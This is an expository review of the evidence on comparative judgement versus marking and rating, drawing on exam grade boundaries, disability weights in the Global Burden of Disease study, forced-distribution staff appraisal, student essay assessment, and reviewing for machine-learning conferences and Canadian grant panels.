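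Research Matters reasonably calls these results plausible, but the test was easy to pass. The interval for a single boundary was typically about 5 per cent of the marks either way, or four marks on an 80-mark paper. No official boundary had moved by more than three marks since the previous year, so keeping the old boundaries would have come at least as close. Comparisons would be more useful in years when papers differ more. Between 2015 and 2016, OCR's GCSE boundaries moved by 4 per cent of the marks on average.

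The official boundaries may also be wrong. They were set largely to keep the share of pupils getting each grade stable, so if pupils had improved, the comparisons ought to produce different boundaries. The pilots cannot show which boundary was right in any particular case.

Examiners' errors matter most when they all make the same one. Examiners have to allow for the difficulty of the questions, and they may be too impressed by good answers to easy ones. If they all were, the boundary for the easier paper would be too low at every grade, and the confidence interval would not reflect the error.

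Errors in the marks affect the estimate in a similar way. Williamson points out that if an examiner marked every script from one year ten marks too low, the estimated difference between the papers would include that error. Isolated errors have much less effect. Williamson took three earlier studies of about 300 pairs each and changed the mark difference of one pair to as much as 70 per cent of the paper's marks. The estimate never moved by more than half a mark. Williamson then added errors of 10 per cent of the marks, all in the same direction, to randomly chosen pairs. It took at least 25 such pairs to move the estimate by 1 per cent of the marks, and 50 pairs moved it by up to 2 per cent on average. Simple averaging would give roughly the same result, since 50 is a sixth of 300 and a sixth of 10 per cent is 1.7 per cent.

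OCR used the method for real grades in autumn 2020, when it held an extra exam series because of the pandemic and the usual statistics were not available. Comparisons helped to set the boundaries for seven papers in English literature, psychology and English language. Simplified studies take about 30 hours of examiners' time per paper, compared with 46 to 139 hours for the pilots in which each script appeared many times. They still take more time than asking examiners to confirm a boundary suggested by the statistics.

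### Disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. It adds the years of life lost to early death to the years lived in poor health, with each year in poor health multiplied by a *disability weight*. These weights needed a scale with a meaningful zero and unit, so 0 means full health and 1 means a loss as bad as death. If a condition has a weight of 0.2, five people who live with it for a year lose as much health as one person who dies a year early.

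The disability weights published in 1996 came from health professionals. According to the forum post *Disability Weights*, a panel in Geneva first agreed on weights for 22 conditions by discussing trade-offs between groups of people, then set weights for several hundred others by comparing them with those 22. Nine further exercises with other experts gave average weights that correlated well with the panel's. This is some evidence that the panel put the conditions in the right order, but it doesn't test the absolute size of the weights, because doubling all of the panel's weights would leave the correlation unchanged.

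For *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012), Salomon, Vos and colleagues surveyed 13,902 members of the public in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 through an open website. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people with different conditions and said which person was healthier. The descriptions covered 220 conditions, 108 of them in the household surveys. The researchers fitted a version of Thurstone's model to the answers. The scores from each survey correlated at 0.9 or more with the scores from all the surveys combined, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

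These scores put the conditions in order and showed the gaps between them, but did not show how far any of them was from full health or from death. One version of the web survey therefore asked a second kind of question about 30 of the conditions. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, reused the question and describe how it works. One health programme saves 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly. Another saves a larger number, between 1,500 and 10,000, from a lifelong condition that is not fatal. The respondent says which programme did more for the health of the population. If the two seem equal when the second programme helps N people, the condition's weight is

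w = 1,000 / N

A condition has a weight of 0.5 if preventing 2,000 cases of it is as good as preventing 1,000 deaths, and 0.1 if it takes 10,000 cases.

Salomon and colleagues used the answers to estimate weights for the 30 conditions, and then fitted a straight line between each condition's comparison score, s, and the log odds of its weight:

ln(w / (1 − w)) = a + b × s

This line supplied the weights for all 220 conditions. Acute schizophrenia had the highest weight, at 0.76, followed by severe multiple sclerosis at 0.71. Mild anaemia's was 0.005.

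An error in the line affects every weight, and the relative error is largest for mild conditions. If a were too high by 0.5, a true weight of 0.50 would become 0.62, an increase of about a quarter, but a true weight of 0.05 would become 0.08, an increase of 60 per cent. The second question also helps least with mild conditions, because its largest number corresponds to a weight of 0.1. More than a quarter of the published weights were below 0.05, and these depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Mild conditions tend to be common, so small weights can add up to a large share of the total.

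The household surveys also left out the second question, so web respondents fixed the scale. They were an unusually well educated group, 93 per cent of whom had higher education. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that their study therefore cannot show whether people in different countries make similar trade-offs between illness and death. The high correlations show agreement only about which conditions are worse than others.

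### Criticism and revision of the weights

Some of the new weights seemed too low. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 in the World Health Organization's earlier estimates to 0.20, and profound intellectual disability received 0.16, less than half the weight of chronic back pain. One explanation is that respondents had to say who was "healthier", and many people would call a blind person perfectly healthy. An anchor can't correct this, because it sets the scale of the weights without changing their order.

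The World Health Organization did not endorse the 2010 study's overall results, pending more detail on the data and methods. For its own estimates, it used most of the weights but changed those for seven groups of conditions, including dementia, infertility, back pain and the loss of sight or hearing (Mathers and Stevens, 2013, *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2011*).

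Haagsma and colleagues repeated the survey with 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The comparisons worked well again, with correlations of at least 0.85 between countries, but the anchoring question failed. Raising the number of people helped by the second programme from 1,500 to 10,000 should have made it far more attractive, but the share who chose it rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. Many people were probably answering at random. The researchers discarded these answers and took the scale from the 2010 weights.

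The next revision pooled the old and new comparisons and used improved descriptions for 30 conditions (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015, *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*).

| Condition | 2010 weight | 2013 weight | Added to the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete hearing loss | 0.033 | 0.215 | difficulty communicating and relating to others |
| Treated spinal injury below the neck | 0.047 | 0.296 | incontinence |
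| Treated spinal injury at the neck | 0.369 | 0.589 | incontinence |
| Severe multiple sclerosis | 0.707 | 0.719 | nothing |
| Mild anaemia | 0.005 | 0.004 | nothing |

Adding a few words to the description of deafness made its weight more than six times as large, while doubling the number of respondents hardly changed most of the other weights. The surveys had agreed only about the conditions as described, and some descriptions left out important parts of the condition.

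The 2013 weights still used the 2010 answers to the anchoring question. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* describes a later Dutch survey that took its scale from the 2013 weights, so it also depends on those answers. If the web respondents of 2010 and 2011 undervalued illness relative to death, all three sets of weights contain the same error, and the comparisons collected since then have not corrected it.

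### Forced distributions in staff appraisal

Some employers impose a standard by fixing what share of people may receive each grade. Under Jack Welch, General Electric told its managers to put 20 per cent of their staff in the top group, 70 per cent in the middle and 10 per cent at the bottom. This *forced distribution* stops lenient managers from giving everyone a high grade. It also assumes that every team has the same share of poor performers. This is another case of the batch effect, and people can lose their jobs because of it.

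If one team of ten is better than another by one standard deviation on average, its weakest member will typically be better than the three weakest people in the other team. Both teams still have to give one bottom grade. Small teams cause trouble even when chance alone decides who works where. In a large firm made up of random teams of ten, the chance that a team contains anyone from the firm's weakest tenth is

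1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

So 35 per cent of the bottom grades go to people outside the weakest tenth, even if every manager ranks the team perfectly. With groups of 50 and five bottom grades in each, the figure is 17 per cent. Larger groups do not remove real differences between departments.

There is nevertheless good evidence that managers judge better when they compare. In *Is It All Relative?* (2011), Goffin and Olson reviewed research on how people rate themselves and others, and found that comparative ratings often predict outside measures better than absolute ratings do. In an earlier meta-analysis, Heneman (1986) found that supervisors' ratings correlated with measured results such as sales at only 0.27 on average, after correction for measurement error, but that the correlation was higher for relative formats.

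These findings support comparative questions more than quotas. A correlation within one group shows whether the manager has put the employees in the right order and spaced them sensibly, but not whether the lowest of them is doing a bad job. Goffin has also worked on a format that needs no quota, the *relative percentile method*, in which the manager places each person on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is average performance. A manager with a strong team can put everybody above 50. To do so fairly, the manager has to know what average performance looks like outside the team, and managers with different ideas of it will again differ in severity.

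Quotas may still improve a workforce. Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith (2005), in *Forced Distribution Rating Systems and the Improvement of Workforce Potential*, simulated firms that dismissed their lowest-ranked employees each year and hired replacements. Staff quality rose noticeably, with most of the gain in the first several years. After that, the lowest-ranked employees are no longer especially weak, but the quota still requires somebody to be ranked last. Such a simulation also can't show how the quota affects cooperation between colleagues competing for the same grades. Microsoft gave up its forced distribution in 2013, partly to encourage teamwork.

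A firm that wants to keep a quota can apply it to a whole department instead of to each team. It then needs managers who know people in several teams and can compare them directly, as Eva did with essays B and C. To know whether the department as a whole is good enough, the firm also needs a description of acceptable work, or examples of it, from outside the department.

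## Comparison and marking in the assessment of student work

Schools regularly use comparative judgement. According to No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, the company has assessed nearly 3 million pieces of writing with it since 2017. Several researchers have tried both comparison and marking on the same or closely matched work. Trained markers did about equally well with either method, while untrained pupils did far better with comparison.

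### Comparisons rebuilt from marks

Comparative judgement differs from ordinary marking in three ways. Several people judge each essay, they say only which of two essays is better, and a statistical model combines their answers. Exam boards usually have one person mark each essay and use the mark as it stands. If comparison does better, any of the three differences could be the reason.

Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, separated the effect of judging essays side by side from that of the pairing and the statistical model. They used the 150 GCSE English essays on which Vitello and Bramley had tried random and adaptive pairs. Seventeen other examiners had each marked all 150, so they could rebuild the random comparisons from marks. For example, if the first examiner had compared essays 131 and 20, Benton and Gallacher took the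 first marker's marks for those essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, choosing at random if the marks were equal. The rebuilt exercise used the same pairs and statistical model as the real one, but nobody had judged two essays side by side.

They then correlated each set of scores with two other results for the same pupils, their marks on an English Language task done at school and marked by teachers, and their results in the whole GCSE in English Literature. Scaled marks in the table are standardised by each marker's own average and spread.

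| Scores used | Minutes per essay | English Language | English Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One raw mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One scaled mark | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two raw marks | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two scaled marks | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Principal examiner's mark | unknown | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Mean of 17 marks | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

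Benton and Gallacher found that real comparisons of essays predicted the other results about as well as comparisons reconstructed from marks. Scaling a single mark closed between a third and a half of the gap in predictive accuracy between one raw mark and the comparisons, and adding a second scaled mark closed the rest. They conclude that placing two essays side by side has no special benefit, and that the method succeeds because it combines many judgements in a good model.

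The sample is too small to support finer distinctions. With 128 pupils, a correlation of 0.57 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.68. Differences between methods are more certain because the methods were compared on the same pupils, but a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 is too small to be meaningful.

The rebuilt comparisons also show how much information a mark loses when it becomes a win or a loss. Each essay's score drew on about 13 marks but predicted no better than the average of two scaled marks. In theory, a large loss is expected if comparing doesn't sharpen perception, because 13.4 appearances are then worth at most 13.4/π, or about four, ratings on a common scale.

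The results look more favourable to comparison when each judgement is considered separately. Markers spent about seven minutes on each essay, while examiners who compared essays spent 3.5 minutes on each pair, a quarter of the time per essay, and their judgements were as good as the markers'. But each essay needed 13 comparisons, so the whole exercise took about as long as marking every essay three times and predicted about as well as marking every essay twice.

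The seven minutes is only a rough estimate. Markers reported taking about 11 minutes over two questions together, and dividing that in proportion to the marks available would give eight minutes for the essay. Double marking would still be quicker than comparison.

The two methods seem to have measured the same thing. The comparison scores correlated at 0.80 with the mean mark. Because the comparison scores had a reliability of 0.72, the correlation could not have been much above √0.72, or 0.85, even if everyone had the same idea of quality. The examiners who made the comparisons were also no more inclined than the principal examiner to favour long essays.

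One essay task can't show that this holds for all student work. These essays were about 500 words long, short enough to keep in mind while reading another. The assessors were examiners, who probably gain less than beginners from seeing a second essay. Every marker had also read the same 150 essays, so conditions were ideal for scaling, with no differences between batches to distort the results.

### Ranking history answers

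Holmes, Black and Morin (2017), in *Rank ordering versus marking*, ran a similar test for Ofqual, England's exam regulator. They took 60 answers to each of three AS-level history questions, all asking pupils to analyse sources. Such questions are among the hardest to mark reliably.

For each question, 12 to 15 examiners put all 60 answers in a single order. To make this manageable, the principal examiner chose six or seven anchor answers, which the examiners discussed at a day's training. The examiners placed each new answer between two anchors and then compared it with its neighbours. They worked from a diagram of the qualities that make a good answer instead of the mark scheme. The marks came from a companion study, in which six to eight examiners marked the same answers.

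The examiners' rankings correlated with the principal examiner's at 0.59 on average, and the orders produced by marking at 0.57, a difference that could easily be chance. Agreement among the examiners was also about the same, at 0.52 for ranking and 0.53 for marking. Because severity and spread don't affect rank correlations, the study tested whether ranking improves the judgement itself, and it found no sign that it does.

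The test was slightly unfair to ranking, because most of the people who ranked had never marked that paper. The few who had marked it agreed more closely with the principal examiner, at 0.66 against 0.58, though this too could be chance. Chamberlain, Francis and Herri (2026) also found that experienced assessors agreed more with the final grade. Whether assessors scored an essay as a whole or by separate criteria made no significant difference in their study. But each assessor gave both scores to the same essay, so one score may have influenced the other.

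The history examiners also compared answers in pairs. Holmes and colleagues combined the examiners' judgements into one order each for marking, ranking and paired comparison, and these orders correlated with each other at between 0.84 and 0.94. All three predicted pupils' marks on their other history paper about equally well.

No More Marking cites this study as evidence that comparison is as accurate as double marking in half the time. The supporting calculation covers only one of the three questions, although Holmes and colleagues report similar patterns for the others. They drew random subsets of the comparisons and found that about 155 comparisons predicted results on the other paper as well as two markers did. This number of comparisons would take 12.5 minutes per answer, compared with 30 minutes for double marking.

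Nobody timed the marking, however. Holmes and colleagues assumed that it took about as long as ranking, 15 minutes per answer. If marking took seven minutes, as Benton and Gallacher estimated for GCSE essays, double marking would take 14 minutes and the advantage would nearly vanish. A set of 155 comparisons is also close to the minimum required for the model to give usable scores, so an organiser who didn't know the exact minimum would have to collect more.

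### A quicker way to mark

If comparison is quick because it does not use a detailed mark scheme, a simpler scheme might make marking quick too. Walland and Benton (2026) tested this on GCSE English essays in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*. In their *levels-only* marking, an examiner chooses a level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, without choosing an exact mark within each level.

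The examiners were the same 15 who had compared pairs and ranked packs of ten in Walland's earlier study, and ten of them did the levels-only marking. Each method used a different set of 150 essays, so that no examiner worked faster from having seen an essay before. The sets had the same distribution of original marks. The last column of the table gives the correlation with pupils' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

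| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | 0.60–0.64 |
| Levels-only marking | 1 | 52 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only marking | 3 | 157 | 0.71 |
| Levels-only marking | 5 | 261 | 0.73 |
| Pairs | 4 | 122 | 0.61 |
| Pairs | 10 | 304 | 0.71 |
| Pairs | 18.67 | 568 | 0.74 |
| Packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.58 |
| Packs of ten | 7.5 | 381 | 0.64 |

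Three marks that gave only a level took about as long in total as one ordinary mark, and they predicted performance on the other essay significantly better. Pairwise comparisons reached the same correlation but took about twice as long. The result for level-only marks fits the calculation that a scale with few points keeps most of the information in an assessor's impression. Choosing the exact mark seems to take much of the time and add little information.

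The comparison between the new methods is less certain, because each was used on different essays and the differences in correlation between them were not significant. The set of essays used for packs of ten may have been an unlucky one, since ordinary marks also predicted least well for that set. The time for ordinary marking came from a live exam, while the other times came from an experiment in which no pupil's grade was at stake.

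Using ordinary marks as the outcome might also favour marking over comparison. To check this, Walland, Benton and their colleague Ireland scored the second essay by comparison as well. The paired comparisons predicted these scores no better than they had predicted the marks.

### Pupils and students as assessors

Comparison has done much better than rating when the assessors are beginners. In *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement* (Jones and Wheadon, 2015), 157 pupils aged 13 to 15 judged 24 answers to a question about fractions, written by pupils at another school. Some, selected at random, chose which of two answers showed the better understanding, and the rest rated each answer from 0 to 100 with a slider. The only criteria for rating were that 0 meant an answer could not be worse and 100 meant it could not be better.

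| Agreement | Comparing | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| With experts using the same format | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Between schools A and B | 0.93 | −0.28 |
| Between schools A and C | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Between schools B and C | 0.85 | −0.17 |

Differences in how pupils used the scale can't explain such a result, because each answer received about 75 ratings, over which most differences in severity would average out. If single ratings had correlated with quality at only 0.2 and the pupils' errors were independent, the average ratings would have correlated with quality at about 0.87. So either the ratings contained almost no information about quality, or the pupils shared the same mistakes.

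The pupils were in much the same position as the students in Hsee and colleagues' study, who rated applicants by their scores on an unfamiliar exam and barely distinguished good scores from bad until they knew the range. But the pupils saw many answers in a row and could have learned the range as they went along. Some may have moved the slider without much thought.

Students usually do far better than this at giving marks. Jones and Wheadon summarise a meta-analysis by Falchikov and Goldfinch, in which students' overall marks correlated with their tutors' at 0.72 on average without criteria and 0.77 with them. The correlation fell to 0.53 when students marked each criterion separately and added up the results. Jones and Wheadon say that their slider does not represent ordinary peer marking. Their experiment shows that comparison can work where a bare rating scale fails, but a better rating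 scale might also have worked.

In an earlier study, *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock (2014) asked 193 first-year mathematics students to compare each other's answers to a calculus question, about 20 pairs each. The students' scores agreed well with those of 20 lecturers and postgraduates in mathematics, though Jones and Wheadon give the correlation as 0.77 in one place and 0.85 in another. Nobody rated the answers, so the study can't show that comparison was better than rating. Jones and Sirl (2017), in *Peer assessment of mathematical understanding using comparative judgement*, also report reliable and valid results from students' comparisons.

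Jones and Alcock's students judged "without criteria" only in the sense that they didn't score each other against a list. Before the test, they had received a list of things to aim for, such as correct statements and well-labelled diagrams. Comparing removes the effect of a judge's severity but not of self-interest. The software accidentally showed students their own answer in 29 comparisons, and they preferred it every time.

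### Long answers in law

Comparison looks less attractive when the work is long. In *Beyond reliability*, Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) tried it on 107 exam papers from two third-year law courses at a Norwegian university. The tax law papers were typically 3,500 to 4,000 words long and the climate law papers 1,000 to 3,000. Each paper already had an A to F grade from one examiner. Nine examiners then made 90 comparisons each, and the course coordinators converted the resulting order into grades without seeing the original ones.

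Comparison and marking gave the same grade to 49 per cent of the climate law papers and 42 per cent of the tax law papers. Their results were within one grade of each other for 97 and 92 per cent respectively. Scale separation reliability was high, at 0.89 and 0.85, but the software chose pairs adaptively, which Bramley and Wheadon showed can inflate reliability.

It is hard to say whether 42 to 49 per cent is low, because the university did not routinely have two people grade each paper. The methods differed by two grades or more on six papers. When a coordinator and an independent examiner regraded these papers separately, they disagreed with each other about the letter grade on at least four.

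The reviewers did agree that comparison had graded three papers too high. It had raised all three to an A, but the reviewers put each at C or D because the papers were clearly structured but weak in legal reasoning. The independent examiner then looked at papers that had moved by a single grade. Of the 26 that comparison had raised, the examiner found 13 fluent and readable and four not. Of the 25 it had lowered, the examiner found none fluent and 17 clearly not fluent. This suggests that fluent writing may raise a paper's grade under comparison, although the examiner apparently knew which papers had gained and which had lost.

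One explanation is that examiners skimmed. Two examiners on the climate law course typically took 18 to 24 seconds to choose between two papers. They saw each paper about three times, so they may have remembered some of them, but nobody can properly read two law papers that quickly. The examiners knew that their choices would not affect any student's grade, which may have made them less careful.

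Haste is probably not the whole explanation. The tax law examiners had to write a reason for each choice and mostly took much longer, with median times from 2 to 22 minutes, but their results agreed less well with the original grades.

### The dispute over validity

If examiners reward readable prose over good reasoning, many comparisons will produce a reliable measure of readability rather than reasoning. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, argue that supporters of comparative judgement have not taken this possibility seriously enough. They say supporters treat the method as valid almost by definition, on the grounds that experts recognise good work when they see it, so the combined opinion of many experts must be right.

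Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, reply that they never believed this. They agree that it would be a poor reason to change how schools assess pupils, and point out that they have spent years testing the method against other measures. In secondary schools, for example, pupils' numeracy predicted their comparison scores for mathematical work, but their writing skill did not. In primary schools, numeracy and writing skill both predicted the scores, so the scores there partly measured how well children write.

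Jones and Inglis also found mostly modest correlations between comparison scores and established tests of mathematical understanding. They note that the established tests often performed poorly. This may explain the modest correlations, but the correlations alone don't show which measure is at fault.

Kelly and colleagues also object that nobody has defined an expert. Researchers have used subject specialists, teachers and experienced examiners as judges, and Alastair Pollitt suggested that any interested person could judge, provided the organisers could discard those who did not fit. If untrained pupils can produce the same order as experts, it is unclear what expertise contributes.

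Jones and Inglis found that knowledge of the subject matters. When people who had not studied mathematics since school compared the work, their judgements were unreliable and agreed only modestly with the experts'. Students who were learning the material came in between. This deals with the worry about novices, but not with disagreement between groups who all know something about the subject. Kelly and colleagues describe an assessment of a chemistry experiment in which pupils favoured factual recall and teachers favoured scientific explanation. Both groups produced reliable scores, at 0.89 and 0.87, so the school could not decide whose judgement to use on the basis of reliability.

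Discarding judges raises a related problem. If the scores are valid because they combine a range of expert opinion, it seems wrong to remove an expert for having an unusual opinion. Jones and Inglis list this objection but do not answer it.

Critics also complain that pairwise comparison lacks criteria. A mark scheme lists in advance what will count, whereas judges who just choose the better essay may reward things that shouldn't count. Jones and Inglis respond that researchers can find out what judges rewarded by interviewing them or by checking which features of the work predict its score. In one mathematics exam, judges said that originality and formal notation helped an answer, while errors and untidy presentation hurt it. Such checks are useful, but they happen after the exam, so they don't help pupils who wanted to know beforehand what to aim for.

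Assessors can also use criteria when comparing pieces of work, as the diagram in the Ofqual study shows. Holmes and colleagues also point out that mark schemes have the disadvantage that teachers may concentrate on whatever earns marks. So choosing between comparison and marking doesn't settle how much assessors or pupils should know about the criteria.

Finally, Kelly and colleagues question the psychological claim that people are better at comparing than at judging one thing alone. Thurstone worked with things people can take in almost at once, such as handwriting, but an examiner comparing two essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on a private standard. Supporters often cite the psychologist Donald Laming, who thought that people compare better than they rate but do both poorly, and concluded that exams should stick to questions with objectively right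 answers. Jones and Inglis do not discuss this objection. Benton and Gallacher's results support the objection for trained markers, but the results from Jones and Wheadon's pupils count against it for beginners.

### Feedback and appeals

A pupil who gets 24 marks out of 40 can ask why they lost the other 16. With comparative judgement, the record shows only which essays judges considered better or worse than theirs. The exam board AQA warns in *Comparative Judgement* that pupils could find it difficult to appeal when it is hard to tell why judges chose as they did.

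Pollitt has proposed sending disputed work for more comparisons. Kelly and colleagues object that more comparisons would not show that the judges had good reasons.

Holmes and colleagues see less need for appeals, because each result rests on the opinions of many people rather than one. This is a good answer to a pupil who suspects a harsh marker, but it doesn't address the concern that all the examiners skimmed the work.

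Organisers can ask judges to write down their reasons, as the tax law examiners did. In Jones and Wheadon's experience, this slows judges down and produces comments with little insight. A teacher can also write feedback afterwards, but Egelandsdal and Færstad note that this feedback played no part in deciding the grade and so doesn't justify it.

Marks are easier to explain than the results of comparisons, but a mark can be explained and still be wrong. The history markers used a detailed scheme and still agreed only moderately with the principal examiner. Simplifying the scheme can also make marks harder to explain, and some of Walland and Benton's examiners worried that levels-only scores gave too little detail.

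For teaching, discussing the answers may matter more than scoring them. Jones and Wheadon let pupils talk to each other while comparing answers, and suggest that a class could then discuss what the highest-ranked ones have in common.

### Which work suits which format

A mark scheme is better than comparison for factual questions and for short answers with a limited range of correct responses. Egelandsdal and Færstad report that five science teachers took 14 hours to compare 154 short answers and three hours to mark them. AQA also considers written criteria more efficient for testing factual recall.

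Comparison is most useful for short, open-ended work whose quality is easier to recognise than to define, such as an explanation of a mathematical idea. Pupils may answer in ways that the author of a mark scheme couldn't predict. Comparison is even more useful when the assessors know the subject but have little experience of marking.

Trained markers put essays of about 500 words in much the same order whether they compare or mark them, so two or three quick marks per essay seem a better use of their time than a dozen comparisons. The evidence comes mainly from GCSE English and from one group of researchers, so an exam board in another subject should first run its own trial and time both methods.

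Comparison suits long essays least, because each extra comparison means reading two more essays, and tired examiners may start to judge by style. The law examiners mostly preferred to keep ordinary grading and use comparison alongside it. They suggested comparing a few papers before marking begins, to agree on a standard, or comparing papers afterwards, to find those with doubtful grades that need another reading. Egelandsdal and Færstad did not test either idea.

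## Scores and rankings in the review of papers and grant proposals

A conference reviewer reads a few long papers, usually from their own field. At NIPS 2016 the average reviewer judged about four papers, and the average paper had five or six reviews. The organisers accepted 568 of 2,425 submissions, so errors in the scores mattered most for papers near the cut-off. Funding bodies work under much the same conditions, often with lower success rates.

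Each reviewer scores so few submissions that it is hard to correct for how harsh or lenient they are, and normalising scores did harm at ICML in 2012. Rankings are vulnerable to the batch effect, in which a submission's rank depends on which others the reviewer was given. Some organisers have therefore collected both scores and rankings, and a few have also asked authors to rank their own papers.

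### The same score in different research areas

*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* examines 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, between 2021 and 2026. It tests whether papers with the same average score had the same chance of acceptance whatever their topic. At each score, the table compares the five topics with the highest acceptance rates to the five with the lowest. Every topic shown had at least 50 papers at that score.

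| Average score | Accepted, all topics | Five highest topics | Five lowest topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.3% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| 4.5 | 15.4% | 29.0% | 3.6% |
| 5.0 | 29.6% | 52.6% | 6.6% |
| 5.5 | 48.0% | 69.6% | 23.8% |
| 6.0 | 73.5% | 87.0% | 49.1% |

Among papers that scored 5.0, those in the topics with the highest acceptance rates were eight times as likely to be accepted as those in the topics with the lowest. This is an extreme figure, and chance explains some of it. If all 55 topics at that score had the same true acceptance rate and about 75 papers each, chance alone would still give the top five topics an average acceptance rate of about 39 per cent and the bottom five about 20 per cent. The table also combines six years in which the score needed for acceptance changed.

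Typical differences are much smaller. In 2026 alone, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics at a score of 5.0 was 6.2 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a median gap of about five points if each topic had 75 papers and a true acceptance rate of 30 per cent. Adding topic to score and year improved predictions of acceptance (p = 0.018, allowing for papers that belong to several topics). So the effect is probably real, but it seems modest for most pairs of topics.

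In the study, papers on chain-of-thought reasoning had an even chance of acceptance at a score of 4.9, while papers on activation functions needed 5.8 for the same chance. The study cannot show which papers were better. If reviewers in one area were a point stricter than elsewhere, an area chair, the senior reviewer who recommends a decision, would be right to accept papers there with lower scores. The data would look the same if the chair just liked the topic. Strict reviewers and strong submissions in fashionable areas would fit the pattern, but generous reviewers there would produce the opposite one. Neither reviewers' stated confidence nor an area's growth explained the differences.

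Replacing the scores with rankings would not show whether papers in one area are better than papers in another, because most reviewers read papers from only one area. Accepting the same share of papers from every area would assume that all areas are equally good. ICLR instead accepted different shares, from 18 per cent for one topic to 46 per cent for another.

### Ties and rankings at NIPS 2016

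Reviewers for NIPS 2016 scored each submission from 1 to 5 on quality, novelty, impact and clarity. The review form defined a 3 as the top 30 per cent of submissions, but nearly 60 per cent of the scores were 3 or higher. It defined a 4 as the top 3 per cent, but reviewers gave that score about 10 per cent of the time for quality, novelty and impact.

Most scores were 2 or 3, so ties were common. Shah and colleagues compared the scores each reviewer gave to every pair of papers they had read, and found that more than 30 per cent of the pairs tied on each feature. Ties were even more common among the accepted papers and an equal number of the highest-scoring rejected ones, where the organisers most needed to tell papers apart.

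After the reviews were in, but before announcing decisions, the organisers asked reviewers to rank the papers they had read. They received 2,189 rankings, which they did not use in the decisions. When a reviewer's median score over the four features differed between two papers, the reviewer's ranking put them in the same order as the scores in about 90 per cent of cases. The rankings therefore added little about pairs that the scores had already separated, and were mainly useful for breaking ties.

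Pairs of reviewers who had read the same two papers agreed on which was better about as often in their rankings as in their scores. The model of an assessor's score predicts this if ranking doesn't sharpen judgement. In both formats, a reviewer's severity and spread don't affect which of the two papers they place higher, so the remaining sources of disagreement are pattern disagreement and occasion noise, which ranking doesn't remove. For the same reason, the result doesn't show how much reviewers differed in severity.

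The test was also slightly harder for rankings. Shah and colleagues left out tied scores, so they tested scores only on pairs in which each reviewer had given the two papers different scores, while the rankings included close calls. Ranking may have improved reviewers' judgement a little, but the harder pairs may have cancelled out the gain. However, reviewers ranked the papers after scoring them, and may have based their rankings largely on those scores.

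Reviewers agreed little about papers near the cut-off. Among the 30 per cent of papers with the highest average scores, two reviewers agreed on the better of two papers about as often as they would by chance. Part of this lack of agreement comes from selecting papers by those same scores. If two papers have similar averages and one reviewer strongly prefers the first, the others must on balance have preferred the second. Still, a ranking that breaks a tie between such papers may reflect only one reviewer's taste.

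Collecting both scores and rankings also exposed some odd reviews. In 55 pairs, a reviewer scored one paper higher on all four features but ranked it lower. In 349 cases, a reviewer ranked a paper with a "fatal flaw" above one without. Shah and colleagues suggest asking such reviewers to explain themselves, and recommend collecting a score for each feature and an overall ranking.

### Grant applications in Canada

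The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR) used rankings to make real funding decisions. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* (Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues, 2023) analyses a programme that the CIHR ran from 2014 to 2017 for leading scientists and promising newcomers. In the first phase, reviewers judged the applicant's record. Applicants who did well submitted a research proposal, which new reviewers judged in the second phase.

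Most applications had five reviewers. Each reviewer gave letter grades on several criteria, and the system converted the grades into a total and listed the reviewer's applications in order. The reviewer then broke any ties and moved applications up or down. Because reviewers had different numbers of applications, CIHR turned the ranks into percentiles and used the average percentile as the final score.

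Tamblyn and colleagues measured reliability by the share of the variance in single reviewers' judgements that came from differences between applications.

| Phase | Applications | Ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's record | 3,156 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Research proposal | 1,096 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

By the Spearman–Brown formula, five rankings were as reliable as about six ratings in the first phase and about nine in the second.

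The source of the gain is less clear. Percentile ranks remove differences between reviewers in severity and spread, and software could have computed them from the raw ratings with no extra work for reviewers. Reviewers also broke ties, which affected about 30 per cent of their applications, and could reconsider their judgements. Tamblyn and colleagues compared the initial ratings with the adjusted ranks, so the gain combines all these effects. If it had come only from removing differences in severity, those differences would have to account for about 8 per cent of the variance of the ratings in the first phase, close to their share at NeurIPS in 2014, and for a third in the second phase. A third seems too much, so breaking ties and reconsidering probably helped. Preselection may also have made the second phase harder for raters, since it left proposals that were more alike.

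Converting ranks to percentiles has drawbacks too. Second place counted as 80 per cent for a reviewer with five applications and about 92 per cent for one with twelve. The conversion also treats every reviewer's batch as equally good, although chairs chose reviewers for their expertise.

In the first phase, disagreement in ratings was about 10 per cent lower for each additional year of reviewing experience, but disagreement in rankings had no clear link with experience. This fits the evidence from schools that comparing helps beginners most.

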